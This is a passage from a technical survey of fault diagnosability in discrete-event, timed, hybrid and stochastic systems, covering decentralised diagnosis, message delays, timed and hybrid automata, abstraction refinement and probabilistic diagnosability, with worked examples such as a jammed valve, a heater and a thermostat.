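(0, 0, 0) –f→ (3, 0, 0) –open→ (4, 1, 0) –flow, command site's copy only→ (4, 2, 0) –close→ (3, 0, 0)

The last three moves can repeat forever. The flow site's copy stays in state 0 throughout, which represents a healthy but slow valve.

With n states and m sites, there are at most 2nᵐ⁺¹ combinations, counting the fault flag. For a system of 100 states, this gives 20,000 for one site, two million for two and 2 × 10²² for ten. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* (Qiu and Kumar, 2005) reports a running time that is also polynomial for a fixed number of sites, with an exponent that grows with that number. Cassez proves the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of sites can vary.

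Like the proof for modular systems, the hardness proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether several automata accept a common word, but it encodes that problem in a single plant. The plant can either silently enter the first automaton, where a fault may follow any accepted word, or produce an event aᵢ and enter automaton i, where no fault can occur. Site i observes every event except aᵢ. Every accepted word ends in a special letter, so an automaton can produce the whole word only if it accepts it. If all the automata accept some word w, no site can detect a fault after w, because each site i cannot rule out the normal run aᵢw. If they accept no common word, there is always some site that can rule out its normal run.

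As with a single observer, the number of combinations limits the delay, so detection in a codiagnosable system takes at most 2nᵐ⁺¹ steps. Cassez gives the exponent as m, which leaves out one of the m + 1 copies. With one site, the corrected formula gives 2n², which matches the bound for the ordinary twin plant.

Qiu and Kumar also extend safe diagnosability to several sites with *safe-codiagnosability*, which requires some site to detect the fault with certainty before the system leaves a set of safe behaviours. In their example, a healthy machine produces one *a* and then any number of *b*s, while a faulty one produces two *a*s first. One site observes *a* and the other observes *b*. The site that observes *a* detects the fault at the second *a*, which is in time only if the damage starts with a later event. Qiu and Kumar show that a codiagnosable system is safe-codiagnosable exactly when,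 in every faulty run that is one event away from being unsafe, some site has already detected the fault.

### Adding a coordinator

In the other two protocols that Debouk and colleagues studied, the sites report to a coordinator, which makes the final diagnosis. Debouk (2000) ranks all three in *A Discrete Event Systems Approach to Failure Diagnosis*. Protocol 3 amounts to codiagnosability, since it has ordinary diagnosers and a trivial coordinator or none. In Protocol 2, the coordinator intersects the sites' lists of possible states. Protocol 1 performs best and is the most complex. Its diagnosers also track earlier states, and its coordinator has one step of memory.

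The split valve shows why a coordinator may need memory. Suppose each site sends the coordinator its current list of possible labelled states, including those reachable through events the site does not observe. After every *close*, both lists contain 0N, a closed and healthy valve, because the command site's observations are consistent with water having flowed and the flow site's are consistent with the valve being between cycles. The intersection of the lists therefore always contains a normal state, and the coordinator never detects the jam.

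A coordinator that remembers its previous list does better. After *open*, that list is {1N, 4F}. If *close* arrives with no report of *flow* in between, the coordinator can eliminate state 1 and conclude that the valve is faulty. This works only if the reports arrive in order. If a report of *flow* is delayed until after the report of *close*, the coordinator raises a false alarm.

Other schemes let a site report a conditional decision, such as "there is a fault unless another site is sure there is none". Hamada and Takai (2024), in *Reliable decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems using single-level inference*, give the exact condition under which such a scheme still detects every fault when some sites' decisions are missing. Takai and Yamamoto (2025) examined two schemes based on intersecting lists and found them incomparable with the inference-based approach, meaning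 that each side can diagnose some systems that the other cannot.

### When nobody knows the order of events

Suppose a coordinator receives each site's complete record but cannot tell how the events at different sites interleave. For the split valve, the two records are still enough to detect the fault, because a healthy valve cannot have closed k + 1 times while water flowed only k times.

The order matters in an air heater described by Wang, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Fault Diagnosis in Discrete Event Systems with Transmission Delay Impairments*. One site has an air-flow sensor, which reports *air* when the flow is normal, and the other has a temperature sensor, which reports *warm* when the coil reaches its target. In a healthy start-up, the fan runs before the coil warms up:

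air, warm, air, air, …

If the fan fails to start, the coil warms up without any air flow, which may begin later:

f, warm, air, air, …

A central observer detects the fault one event after it happens, because *warm* comes first. Once *air* has followed, however, the sites' separate records cannot reveal the fault. The temperature site has recorded *warm* once and the air-flow site has recorded *air* at least once, and a healthy heater can produce the same two records.

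The table compares what different observers can do in these two examples:

| Information available | Split valve | Heater | Can an algorithm always check whether it is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events in their true order | detects the jam | detects the fault | yes, in polynomial time |
| Each site's complete record, without the order between sites | detects the jam | misses the fault | no |
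| Each site's own record only | misses the jam | misses the fault | yes, PSPACE-complete |

The middle row is the hardest to check, although its observers have more information than those in the last row. *Joint observability* asks whether the observers' combined records always reveal which kind of run occurred. An algorithm can decide this for one observer, but Tripakis (2001) proved in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* that none can for two or more. Sengupta and Tripakis (2002), in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable*, proved the corresponding result for detecting faults within a bounded delay.

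Searching for a single normal run that matches every record at once is difficult. When the faulty heater produces *warm*, the normal copy must already have produced an *air* that the faulty copy has yet to match, so the search has to keep track of this unmatched event. In other systems the backlog of unmatched events can grow without limit, and a finite set of state combinations cannot represent it. Codiagnosability avoids the problem by giving each site its own normal copy. With a central observer, the problem does not arise because the faulty and normal copies produce each observed event together.

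Sengupta (1999), in *Diagnosis and Communication in Distributed Systems*, identifies systems that a central observer can diagnose but for which no exchange of messages between the sites can replicate that observer's information. The undecidable version of decentralised diagnosis has delays with no upper limit. Qiu and Kumar add that this version is too weak to guarantee detection by sites whose messages can be delayed indefinitely. The stronger property that such sites need is decidable.

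### Messages with a bounded delay

Wang and colleagues give each message a timestamp and limit its delay. If the sites are a distance D apart and T measures the efficiency of transmission, a message takes at most D/T steps, rounded up to a whole number. A system is *K^T-codiagnosable* if, within K events of a fault, at least one site can be certain of it from its own observations and the messages it has received. For the same K,

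K-codiagnosable ⇒ K^T-codiagnosable ⇒ K-diagnosable

where the first property allows no communication and the last assumes a central observer.

In the heater example, the sites are a distance of 2 apart and must detect the fault within three events. Without communication, neither can ever do so. With T = 2, a message takes at most one event to arrive. When the temperature site observes *warm*, a message reporting any earlier *air* must already have arrived. If no such message has arrived, the fault must have occurred, and the site detects it one event after it happened.

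With T = 1, a message can take two events to arrive. After *f, warm, air, air*, the temperature site may have received neither report of *air*, so it cannot rule out a healthy heater that has just produced *air, warm* and whose report of *air* is still on its way. But the air-flow site has received the report of *warm*, and the timestamp shows that *warm* came before both *air* events. That site can therefore diagnose the fault, so the system is K^T-codiagnosable for K = 3.

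The same heater shows that neither implication holds in reverse. For K = 3 and T = 1, it is K^T-codiagnosable but not K-codiagnosable. For K = 1 and T = 1, it is not K^T-codiagnosable because both messages may still be in transit, although a central observer would already be certain.

Slow messages here only postpone detection. With T = 1, even the temperature site can confirm the fault after a fourth event. Lafortune and colleagues make the general point that delays matter less than lost messages, because diagnosability requires detection within some bound, not by a particular time. But if the engineer's deadline fixes K, a message that takes too long is no better than a lost one.

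To check the property, Wang and colleagues build a *delay recorder*, a copy of the model that also counts the events since the fault and keeps a countdown for messages that could distinguish a faulty run from a normal one. The countdown starts when the relevant event occurs, drops by one with each further event, and reaches zero when the message must have arrived. They then build a twin plant from the recorder and search it for a faulty run and a normal run that match at one site while both countdowns are still above zero. They repeat the search for the other site and look for a faulty run that both sites could mistake for a normal one. For the heater with T = 1, the final twin plant has 31 states. Only one of them pairs a fault that the temperature site could miss with a normal run at the air-flow site, and in that state a countdown has already reached zero.

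The recorder has to select which messages to track. The heater keeps reporting *air*, so its latest report may always be in transit, even after an earlier report has arrived that is enough to determine whether the fault occurred. Tracking every report would therefore make the fault appear undetectable. Choosing which messages to track can take exponential time in the worst case, and Wang and colleagues work out the details only for two sites.

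### Late observations at a single site

Observations can also reach a central observer late. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* handles this with a *delay observer*, an ordinary observer whose list of possible states also records how long the latest reports may still take to arrive.

Its example is a heater with an added dust sensor. Excess dust leads to an unobservable vibration and then to a fan failure, after which the temperature sensor reports overheating. Air flow may then resume. The transmission distance is 3, and the observer must detect the failure within three events. With T = 1, reports can arrive three events late. If the fan fails and the sensors then report overheating once and air flow twice, the observer may still have received only the dust report, which is also consistent with a fan that has not failed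 yet. With T = 2, reports arrive at most two events late, so the observer has received the overheating report by then and can be certain of the failure. With the slower connection, T = 1, extending the deadline to four events would also let the observer be certain in time.

Delays also affect predictions. In this model, excess dust always leads to a failure, so the dust report is a warning. If the report arrives two events late, the observer may not receive it until the fan fails. The failure is then unpredictable under the usual definition, which requires a warning before the fault. It is still predictable under the paper's revised definition, although an operator who receives the warning as the fan fails has no time to act.

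## How is diagnosability established when time and continuous dynamics matter?

Most of the models so far record only the order of events, so they measure a delay by counting events, but an operator who has to shut down a plant needs to know the delay in seconds. Timing can also help reveal a fault. In the earlier example of a jam that trips the controller, an observer could conclude nothing from silence. But if a healthy controller always issues its next command within ten seconds, an observer who has seen no command for eleven seconds knows that something is wrong.

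### Timed automata

A *timed automaton* is a finite automaton with clocks, variables that all increase with time at the same rate. A transition may have a *guard*, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the transition occurs, and it may reset some clocks to zero. A state may have an *invariant*, a condition that must hold while the system stays there.

Projection erases the hidden events but keeps the elapsed time, so the observer sees only the observable events and the time between them. For example, if a hidden event occurs 1.0 time units after *a*, and *c* occurs 2.7 time units after that, the observer sees *a* and then *c* 3.7 time units later. A system is *Δ-diagnosable* if an observer can detect every fault with certainty within Δ time units of its occurrence, and diagnosable if it is Δ-diagnosable for some Δ.

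Cassez illustrates this with an example by Stavros Tripakis, an automaton A(α) with one clock x and an adjustable number α. The event *a* resets the clock, and the system then takes one of two branches:

| Branch | Hidden event | When it can occur | When *b* can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | harmless | x ≤ 3 | while x ≤ 3 |
| faulty | fault f | α < x ≤ 6 | while x ≤ 6 |

Both branches produce *a* and then *b*, so without a clock the fault is not diagnosable.

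The system is diagnosable with a clock and α = 3. The fault can occur only when more than 3 time units have passed since *a*, so a later *b* shows that the fault has occurred and an earlier one rules it out. Since *b* must occur by x = 6, it follows the fault within 3 time units. A bound of 2 is too short because the fault may occur just after x = 3 and *b* only at x = 6, and until then the system might still be waiting in the state before the fault.

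With α = 2, the fault can occur early enough to look normal:

faulty run: a, 2.5 time units, f, 0.2 time units, b, silence

normal run: a, 2.5 time units, harmless event, 0.2 time units, b, silence

In both runs the observer sees *b* 2.7 time units after *a*, and then nothing more. No Δ is long enough to tell the runs apart, so A(2) is not diagnosable. An observer could still detect the fault in any run where *b* comes more than 3 time units after *a*, but diagnosability requires detecting it in every faulty run.

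### Checking a timed automaton

The twin plant also works for timed automata. Each copy has its own clocks, and one extra clock starts at the first fault. The system fails the test for a given Δ if a faulty copy and a fault-free copy can produce the same timed record until the extra clock reaches Δ.

Clocks have infinitely many possible values, so the search groups them into *regions*, sets of values that allow the same sequences of moves. With k clocks and a largest constant K, each state can have up to

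k! · 2ᵏ · Kᵏ

regions. For K = 6, that is 12 for one clock, 288 for two and nearly 500,000 for four. The twin plant doubles the number of clocks, which makes this growth worse.

Tripakis proved in 2002 that checking diagnosability of a timed automaton is PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof reduces from the PSPACE-complete problem of whether a timed automaton can reach a given state. It adds two loops at that state, one with a hidden fault and one with a harmless hidden event. If the automaton can reach the state, the two loops produce identical records and the fault is not diagnosable; otherwise the fault never occurs, so the automaton is diagnosable.

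Clocks can also make the check give a wrong result in two ways. The normal copy might reach a state where its invariant stops time from passing. No long faulty run could then match it, so the system would appear diagnosable only because time had stopped in the model. The faulty copy might instead perform infinitely many events in a finite time, as a jammed valve would if each rattle took half as long as the one before. Such a run, called *Zeno*, is physically impossible and should not count as a counterexample. Cassez therefore requires that the normal copy never block time, and adds a small automaton that ticks once per time unit, so that only matching runs with infinitely many ticks count.

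As with finite automata, the detection delay in a diagnosable system is bounded. Cassez proves that if the twin plant with the ticking automaton has N combinations of states and regions, every fault is detectable within N/2 + 1 time units. Searching up to this bound is an impractical way to check diagnosability because it can raise the running time from 2ⁿ to 2^(n²), a far larger increase than for a finite automaton. It is much better to search directly for infinite matching runs, using Büchi emptiness.

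A diagnoser for a timed automaton can also be harder to run. A finite table is always enough for a finite automaton, but Cassez notes that the diagnoser for a timed automaton may need to be a Turing machine, a general computer with unlimited memory.

### Hybrid automata

Clocks are the simplest continuous variables. Others, such as temperature, position and speed, change at rates that depend on the state of the machine, and these changes determine when events occur. Deng, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of Hybrid Automata Diagnosability with Measurement Uncertainty*, give the example of a bouncing ball that an observer can hear but not see. The intervals between bounces can reveal that the ball is leaking.

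A *hybrid automaton* combines discrete modes with continuous motion. Zaatiti, Ye and colleagues write it as H = (Q, X, S₀, Σ, F, Inv, T) in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction-Refinement for Hybrid Systems Diagnosability Analysis* (2018). Q is the set of modes, X the set of continuous variables, S₀ the set of initial states and Σ the set of events. F gives the rates at which the variables change in each mode, and Inv gives each mode's invariant. T lists the possible jumps between modes, including their guards and resets. A timed automaton is the special case in which every variable increases at rate 1.

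Their example is a thermostat with temperature x:

off: ẋ = −x, while x ≥ 68; may switch on when x ≤ 70

on: ẋ = −x + 100, while x ≤ 82; may switch off when x ≥ 80

The thermostat starts in the *off* mode, at a temperature between 80 and 90. A hidden fault can occur while the heater is on, making the heater too strong and changing the 100 to 120. The observer sees the switching events and the temperature.

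The definition of diagnosability is the same as for timed automata, except that the observations now include any continuous variables that the sensors measure.

This thermostat is simple enough to check by hand, even if the observer has only the switching events and a clock. In the *on* mode, warming from x₀ to x₁ takes ln((100 − x₀)/(100 − x₁)) time units, and the fault replaces both 100s with 120. The heater switches on between 68 and 70 and off between 80 and 82, which gives these ranges:

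| Phase | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| heating, healthy | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| heating, faulty | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| cooling between heating phases | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The two heating ranges do not overlap, so the first complete heating phase after the fault reveals it. The longest possible delay is about 0.82 time units, made up of the rest of the current heating phase, one cooling phase and one more heating phase.

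No algorithm can decide diagnosability for every hybrid automaton. Deciding whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state is *undecidable*, meaning that every program for it fails to give a correct answer for some inputs. Allowing just one clock of a timed automaton to stop in some modes is enough to make reachability undecidable. Adding the same two loops as before, one faulty and one harmless, turns any reachability question into a diagnosability question, so an algorithm that decided diagnosability would also decide reachability.

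### Proving the property on a simpler model

Engineers usually check an *abstraction*, a simpler model that has every behaviour of the original and perhaps some extra ones. If a faulty run and a normal run of the original system can produce the same observations forever, so can the corresponding runs of the abstraction. Therefore, if the abstraction is diagnosable, the original is too.

A negative result is less conclusive, because one of the two matching runs may exist only in the abstraction. Such a counterexample is called *spurious*. Methods differ in how much of the continuous motion they keep and in what one can conclude from a negative result.

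### Turning measurements into events

One approach converts the continuous measurements into extra events and then applies the ordinary discrete-event theory. *Diagnosability analysis of hybrid systems cast in a discrete-event framework* (Bayoudh and Travé-Massuyès, 2014) does this with *mode signatures*. A mode's signature is the pattern of results that a set of consistency tests gives in that mode. Each test, like the residuals described earlier, checks whether the measurements satisfy an equation of the model.

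For the thermostat with a temperature sensor, the equations of the modes provide three tests:

| Mode | ẋ + x = 0 | ẋ + x = 100 | ẋ + x = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, healthy or faulty | holds | fails | fails |
| on, healthy | fails | holds | fails |
| on, faulty | fails | fails | holds |

If the fault occurs while the heater is on, the second test starts to fail and the third starts to hold. The method adds this change to the model as an observable *signature event*. While the heater is off, the healthy and faulty modes have the same signature, so an observer cannot tell them apart until the heater switches on again.

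The abstraction keeps the original events and preserves which modes the continuous measurements can distinguish, but drops the equations and the durations. If the abstraction is diagnosable, so is the hybrid system, as long as the tests respond before the system changes mode again. A negative result applies only to observers who ignore the time between events. For example, without the temperature sensor, the thermostat has no signature events, and the heater switches on and off in the same order whether it is healthy or faulty. The abstraction is then not diagnosable, although an observer with a clock would detect the fault within 0.82 time units.

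Bayoudh and Travé-Massuyès illustrate the method on the attitude and orbit control system of a spacecraft.

### Starting from the coarsest model

A few facts about the continuous motion may be enough to decide diagnosability without computing signatures for every mode. Grastien, Travé-Massuyès and Puig (2016), in *Solving Diagnosability of Hybrid Systems via Abstraction and Discrete Event Techniques*, start with the most abstract discrete model and add such facts only when a counterexample makes them necessary.

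The abstraction can include two kinds of fact about the continuous motion: that two modes are certain to produce different observations, and that a set of modes is *ephemeral*, meaning the system cannot stay in it forever.

The thermostat with a temperature sensor needs both kinds. The coarsest model contains only the modes and the switching events, so a healthy run and a faulty run can match forever. But healthy and faulty heating produce different temperature curves, which rules out any pair of runs that keeps returning to those two modes. The two runs could still match by staying in the *off* modes, where their equations are the same, but those modes are ephemeral because the temperature falls until the heater has to switch on. Adding both facts to the model rules out all counterexamples to diagnosability.

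If any of the successive models is diagnosable, the hybrid system is too. If the analysis finds a counterexample but no fact that removes it, the method cannot prove diagnosability. The system may still be diagnosable for a reason that these two kinds of fact cannot express, such as the difference between a heating phase of 0.3 time units and one of 0.5.

### Refinement guided by counterexamples

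An abstraction can represent durations if it is a timed automaton. Zaatiti and colleagues divide the continuous state space of each mode into regions, and represent each region in each mode as one state of the automaton. Transitions connect neighbouring regions if the continuous motion can cross from one to the other. Clock constraints limit how long the system can stay in each region, using bounds computed from the equations for the continuous dynamics.

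The time spent in a region has a finite upper bound if, for example, some variable's rate of change is never zero there. Near an equilibrium there may be no bound. A variable that follows ẋ = −x approaches zero but never reaches it, whereas one that follows ẋ = −√x reaches zero from x = 4 in 4 time units.

The method then repeats three steps:

1. Check the timed automaton with a twin plant. If it is diagnosable, so is the hybrid system.
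2. Otherwise, take the pair of runs that the check returns and test whether the hybrid automaton can produce it. If it can, the hybrid system is not diagnosable.
3. If it cannot, divide the regions further so that this pair disappears, and start again.

A pair can be spurious because one of its runs includes states the real system cannot reach or timing it cannot meet, or because a measured variable would distinguish the two runs.

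For the thermostat, the initial abstraction has no time limits. The first counterexample stays in the *off* mode for 0.5 time units, during which the temperature would fall to between 48.5 and 54.6, far below the limit of 68. Zaatiti and colleagues split the *off* mode at 80 degrees and limit the time in the upper region to 0.12 time units and in the lower region to 0.16. The exact time limit for the lower region is ln(80/68), or about 0.1625, so a safe abstraction must round it up to 0.17. Rounding down to 0.16 excludes some real behaviour, so a positive result would no longer carry over to the original system.

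In the second counterexample, the heater is on for 0.5 time units in both runs, and in one of them the fault occurs after 0.4. The healthy run ends between 80.5 and 81.8 degrees and the faulty one between 82.9 and 83.7. These ranges do not overlap, so the temperature sensor would distinguish the runs. The faulty run also exceeds 82 degrees, which the model does not allow.

To remove similar pairs as well, the method computes how long the two runs can look alike. Suppose the temperature is between a and b when the fault occurs. After a further time s, the healthy temperature is at most 100 − (100 − b)e⁻ˢ and the faulty one is at least 120 − (120 − a)e⁻ˢ. The faulty range is entirely above the healthy one once

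s > ln((b − a + 20)/20)

For a = 79 and b = 79.9, this time is 0.044. The next abstraction includes it as a time limit, after which the two runs must have different observations.

Zaatiti and colleagues end the example here, without a final check of the refined model. The hand calculation above already shows that the fault is diagnosable, since adding a temperature sensor cannot make diagnosis harder for an observer who has a clock. The example shows how few refinements may be needed, but in 2018 Zaatiti and colleagues had not yet automated the analysis of counterexamples or tested the method on real systems.

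The process may never end, as expected from the undecidability result. The second step has to approximate the states the hybrid automaton can reach, so it may fail to confirm a genuine counterexample, in which case refinement continues. Zaatiti and colleagues suggest stopping at a chosen precision, since neither the model's parameters nor the sensors are perfectly accurate.

### Durational graphs

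A negative result for the abstraction can also hold for the original system if the abstraction is close enough to it. *Diagnosability of hybrid automata with measurement uncertainty* (Di Benedetto, Di Gennaro and D'Innocenzo, 2008) uses a *durational graph* as the abstraction. This is a restricted timed automaton in which each transition has an interval of possible durations, and checking its diagnosability takes time polynomial in the number of its states. Di Benedetto and colleagues' earlier method transferred only positive results to the original system, and an engineer could not tell how much precision the abstraction had lost.

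The 2008 version bounds that loss with a number ε. Every run of the hybrid automaton has a matching run in the graph, and vice versa. Matching runs visit corresponding states and produce the same outputs, and each duration in one is within ε of its counterpart in the other. Corresponding states must be either both faulty or both normal.

Exact comparisons no longer work, because two runs with identical timing in one model may have slightly different timing in the other. Di Benedetto and colleagues therefore define *(δd, δm)-diagnosability*, where δd limits the detection delay and δm allows for error in measuring time. For every run ρ that has continued for at least δd after a fault, and every normal run ρ′, it requires

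d(P(ρ), P(ρ′)) > δm

where P gives the observed record. The distance d is the largest difference between corresponding time intervals in the two records, or infinity if their outputs differ. The published definition has ≤ instead of >, which would reverse its meaning.

Let m be the shortest time that the system can spend in a mode. The theorem then has two parts:

- If the graph is (δd, δm)-diagnosable, the original system is (δd · m/(m − ε), δm − 2ε)-diagnosable.
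- If the graph is not (δd, δm)-diagnosable, the original system is not (δd · (1 − ε/m), δm + 2ε)-diagnosable.

The term 2ε appears because the timing of each run can shift by ε. The delay changes by a factor because each transition can add an error of ε but takes at least m. Suppose m is 1 second, ε is 0.01 seconds, and the engineer checks the graph for a delay of 10 seconds and a timing error of 0.1 seconds. A positive result guarantees detection in the original system within about 10.1 seconds if the timing error is at most 0.08 seconds. A negative result rules out detection within 9.9 seconds with a timing error of 0.12 seconds. A more precise graph narrows the gap between these two sets of bounds.

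The case study is an electromagnetic valve for an engine without a camshaft. One magnet pulls the valve open and another pulls it shut, and a healthy valve takes about 1.45 milliseconds to travel between them. The observer sees only the times at which the valve hits each magnet. The fault is a sudden loss of more than 69 per cent of the spring's stiffness. Friction may also change, to anywhere between a tenth and three times its normal value.

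Di Benedetto and colleagues divide the possible values of stiffness and friction into 6 faulty sets and 33 safe ones. Each set is paired with each of the valve's four modes, so the graph has 156 states. They find that a monitor can detect the fault within 4.7 milliseconds, a little more than three healthy travel times, if its timing error is at most 0.06 milliseconds. In this simplified model, they can compute the shortest and longest travel times exactly, so ε is zero and the same figures apply to the hybrid automaton.

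### Covering the initial states with simulations

Dividing a continuous space into a grid takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. Deng and colleagues instead build an abstraction from simulated runs. They choose an initial state, simulate the system for a fixed time, and compute a neighbourhood of initial states whose runs all produce the same events at nearly the same times. They repeat this from other states until the neighbourhoods cover all possible initial states. A finite number of simulations then represents infinitely many runs, and a program can compare the simulations in pairs.

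"Nearly" refers to a relative distance between two durations:

d(t₁, t₂) = |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂)

Under this measure, intervals of 1 and 2 seconds are as far apart as intervals of 100 and 200 seconds. Deng and colleagues chose it because hidden events merge intervals. For example, one run may have two consecutive intervals of 1 second and another two of 1.1 seconds. If the event between the two intervals is hidden, the observer sees single intervals of 2 and 2.2 seconds. The absolute difference doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, but the relative distance is still about 0.048.

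If the simulated runs are (δd, δm)-diagnosable and represent the real ones to within ε, the hybrid automaton is

(δd · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), δm − 2ε)-diagnosable

where δm is now also a relative distance. This result holds only for the period that the simulations cover.

Close to a guard, a tiny change in the initial state can change which event occurs, so the neighbourhoods there can become so small that no finite number of them covers the whole set. Deng and colleagues solve this by letting a simulated run trigger an event when it comes within a small distance of the guard. Some simulated runs may then be impossible in the real system, so a positive result carries over to that system but a negative one may not. A negative result also carries over if every simulated run is within ε of a real one, which Deng and colleagues say they can ensure by making the distance from the guard small enough.

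The example has two continuous variables and nine modes. Both variables start between 2.2 and 2.3, and the fault is entering mode 8. Every change of mode produces the same output, so only the timing can reveal the fault. With ε = 0.1, simulations from 11 initial states cover the whole initial set over 1.5 time units. Five of these runs are normal and six are faulty.

Two of these runs show how the timing reveals the fault:

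| Run | Modes | Time to first output | Time from first to second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 7, 4, 1 | 0.1635 | 1.1552 |
| faulty | 7, 8, 9 | 0.1635 | 0.3466 |

Both runs produce their first output at the same moment, when the faulty run enters mode 8. The runs differ in the second interval, with a relative distance of 0.8086/1.5018 = 0.5384. The simulated runs are therefore (0.3466, 0.5384)-diagnosable, so by the formula the hybrid automaton is (0.4236, 0.3384)-diagnosable.

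Deng and colleagues also construct the diagnoser, which works by elimination like the earlier ones. It stores the simulated runs and discards those whose outputs or intervals do not fit the record. It raises the alarm when every remaining run contains the same single fault. Because measurement errors can shift two different runs toward each other, each measurement's error may take up at most half of the 0.3384 margin. In this example, a measured interval can therefore be up to 29 per cent too short or 41 per cent too long without causing a false or late alarm.

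The simulations last 1.5 time units, but the runs they represent may be somewhat faster or slower. The guarantee therefore covers only about the first 1.23 time units of operation (1.5 × 0.9/1.1).

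## What can be guaranteed when measurements are noisy or behaviour is random?

In a model without probabilities, one run that hides a fault forever makes the fault undiagnosable, even if that run will almost certainly never happen. With sensor noise, readings from two runs almost never match exactly, so a diagnoser needs a rule for how large a difference must be to count as evidence. Researchers have addressed both problems by weakening the definition of diagnosability, and each weaker definition drops a different part of the original guarantee.

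### Detection with probability one

A *stochastic automaton* gives every transition a probability, and the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005), in *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems*, used this model to define two weaker forms of diagnosability. The first, *A-diagnosability*, still requires certainty before an alarm but lets the alarm be late with a small probability:

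(∀ε > 0) (∃N ∈ ℕ) (∀s ∈ Ψ(Σ_f)) (∀n ≥ N) [ Pr(t : D fails for st | ‖t‖ = n) < ε ]

Here s is a string that ends in a fault, t is a continuation of s, and D is the condition from the original definition that every string with the same observations as st contains a fault. The continuations of length n that leave the fault uncertain must have a total probability below ε.

The valve that can idle forever meets this definition if it has a flow sensor. Suppose that, after a jam, the controller either waits or issues *open*, each with probability ½. The jam stays hidden for n events only if the controller waits n times, or waits n − 1 times and then issues *open*. Each case has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the jam is still hidden after n events with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is below 0.1 per cent after 11 events. This probability is never zero for any fixed n, so the jam is still undiagnosable in the original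 sense.

For finite automata, A-diagnosability is equivalent to weak diagnosability. If every faulty situation has some continuation that reveals the fault, a random run will eventually take one. The exact probabilities therefore affect how long detection takes but not whether it happens.

An observer that detects every fault may still be unable to recognise a healthy run. *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems* (Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux, 2014) gives an example in which a healthy system outputs *a* forever, while a faulty one outputs *a* a random number of times and then *b* forever. A faulty run almost surely produces a *b*, which proves the fault. During a healthy run, the observer can never rule out a fault, because a faulty system could have produced the same string of *a*s so far. The paper defines stricter properties that also cover healthy runs.

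### When no observation is conclusive

The second form, *AA-diagnosability*, also drops the requirement of certainty. It replaces D with a condition D_α, which holds if the probability of a fault, given the observations, is above α. The definition must hold for every α < 1 and every ε > 0, so an observer who waits long enough can make the chances of a false alarm and a missed fault both as small as desired.

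Haddad (2016), in *Fault Diagnosis in Probabilistic Systems*, illustrates this with a system that silently becomes faulty or stays healthy at the start, with probability ½ each. It then outputs letters at random:

| | Probability of *a* | Probability of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| healthy | ¾ | ¼ |
| faulty | ¼ | ¾ |

Both versions can produce every sequence of letters, so no observation ever proves the fault and the system is not A-diagnosable. But each *b* makes a fault three times as likely relative to health, and each *a* does the opposite. After n_a letters *a* and n_b letters *b*, the probability that the system is healthy is

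1 / (1 + 3^(n_b − n_a))

The probability that no fault has occurred is ¾ after *a*, ½ after *ab*, ¼ after *abb* and 1/10 after *abbb*. In a faulty run, the *b*s increasingly outnumber the *a*s, so this probability tends to zero.

An engineer could raise the alarm when the *b*s lead by five. The probability that the system is healthy at that point is 1/244. A faulty system takes ten letters on average to reach that lead, and the probability that a healthy system ever reaches it is 1/243. Requiring a lead of 13 reduces both probabilities to less than one in a million and raises the average wait for a faulty system to only 26 letters.

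AA-diagnosability is also useful when sensors occasionally miss events, because such misses can rule out ordinary diagnosability. Suppose the valve has a position switch and a flow meter, each of which independently misses its event 1 per cent of the time, and the valve jams once in a million cycles. In a healthy cycle, the probability that neither sensor reports is 1 in 10,000. After one cycle with no report, the probability of a jam is about 1 per cent. After two in a row it is about 99 per cent, and after three the odds in favour of a jam are about a million to one.

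Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia's *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, which was motivated by nuclear power, also allows sensors to report the wrong event. In its example, a sensor reports event *b* correctly with probability 0.8, reports a different event with probability 0.1, and misses it with probability 0.1. The paper converts such a system into a stochastic automaton whose events are the sensor's outputs, so the tests for reliable sensors apply to it.

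### The cost of checking the probabilistic versions

A twin plant can't decide A-diagnosability, for the same reason it can't decide weak diagnosability. Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2014 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and found an error in a polynomial-time test that Chen and Kumar had published the year before. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) corrected that test and also proved the problem PSPACE-hard.

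As Haddad (2026) explains in *Semantical and Algorithmic Features of Diagnosis and Prediction*, the correct check, like the one for weak diagnosability, tracks the system's state together with the set of normal states that fit the record. A finite random system almost surely ends up in a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If one of these groups contains a faulty state paired with a non-empty set, there is a positive probability that the fault stays ambiguous forever. Otherwise, the set almost surely becomes empty after a fault. The number of possible sets is exponential, but a program can explore them using polynomial memory.

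The hardness proof uses a system that follows a nondeterministic automaton in normal runs and outputs random letters after a fault. If the automaton can reach a point from which it can produce any sequence of letters, the fault may never become certain. Otherwise, the random letters eventually form a sequence that no normal run can produce. Deciding which case holds is PSPACE-complete.

Thorsley and Teneketzis had found exact conditions for A-diagnosability but only sufficient ones for AA-diagnosability. Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2016), in *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems*, proved that a program can check AA-diagnosability in polynomial time, which makes the approximate property easier to check than the exact one. Lefaucheux, in *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems*, describes how. The method compares two states by a distance:

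d(s, s′) = max over E of [ Pr(E from s) − Pr(E from s′) ]

where E is any set of infinite records. A distance of 1 means that some statistical test eventually tells the two states apart with probability one. In the example with letters, the test is whether *b* is more frequent than *a* in the long run. The system fails to be AA-diagnosable exactly when two runs with the same observations can lead to a faulty state and a permanently healthy one at a distance below 1.

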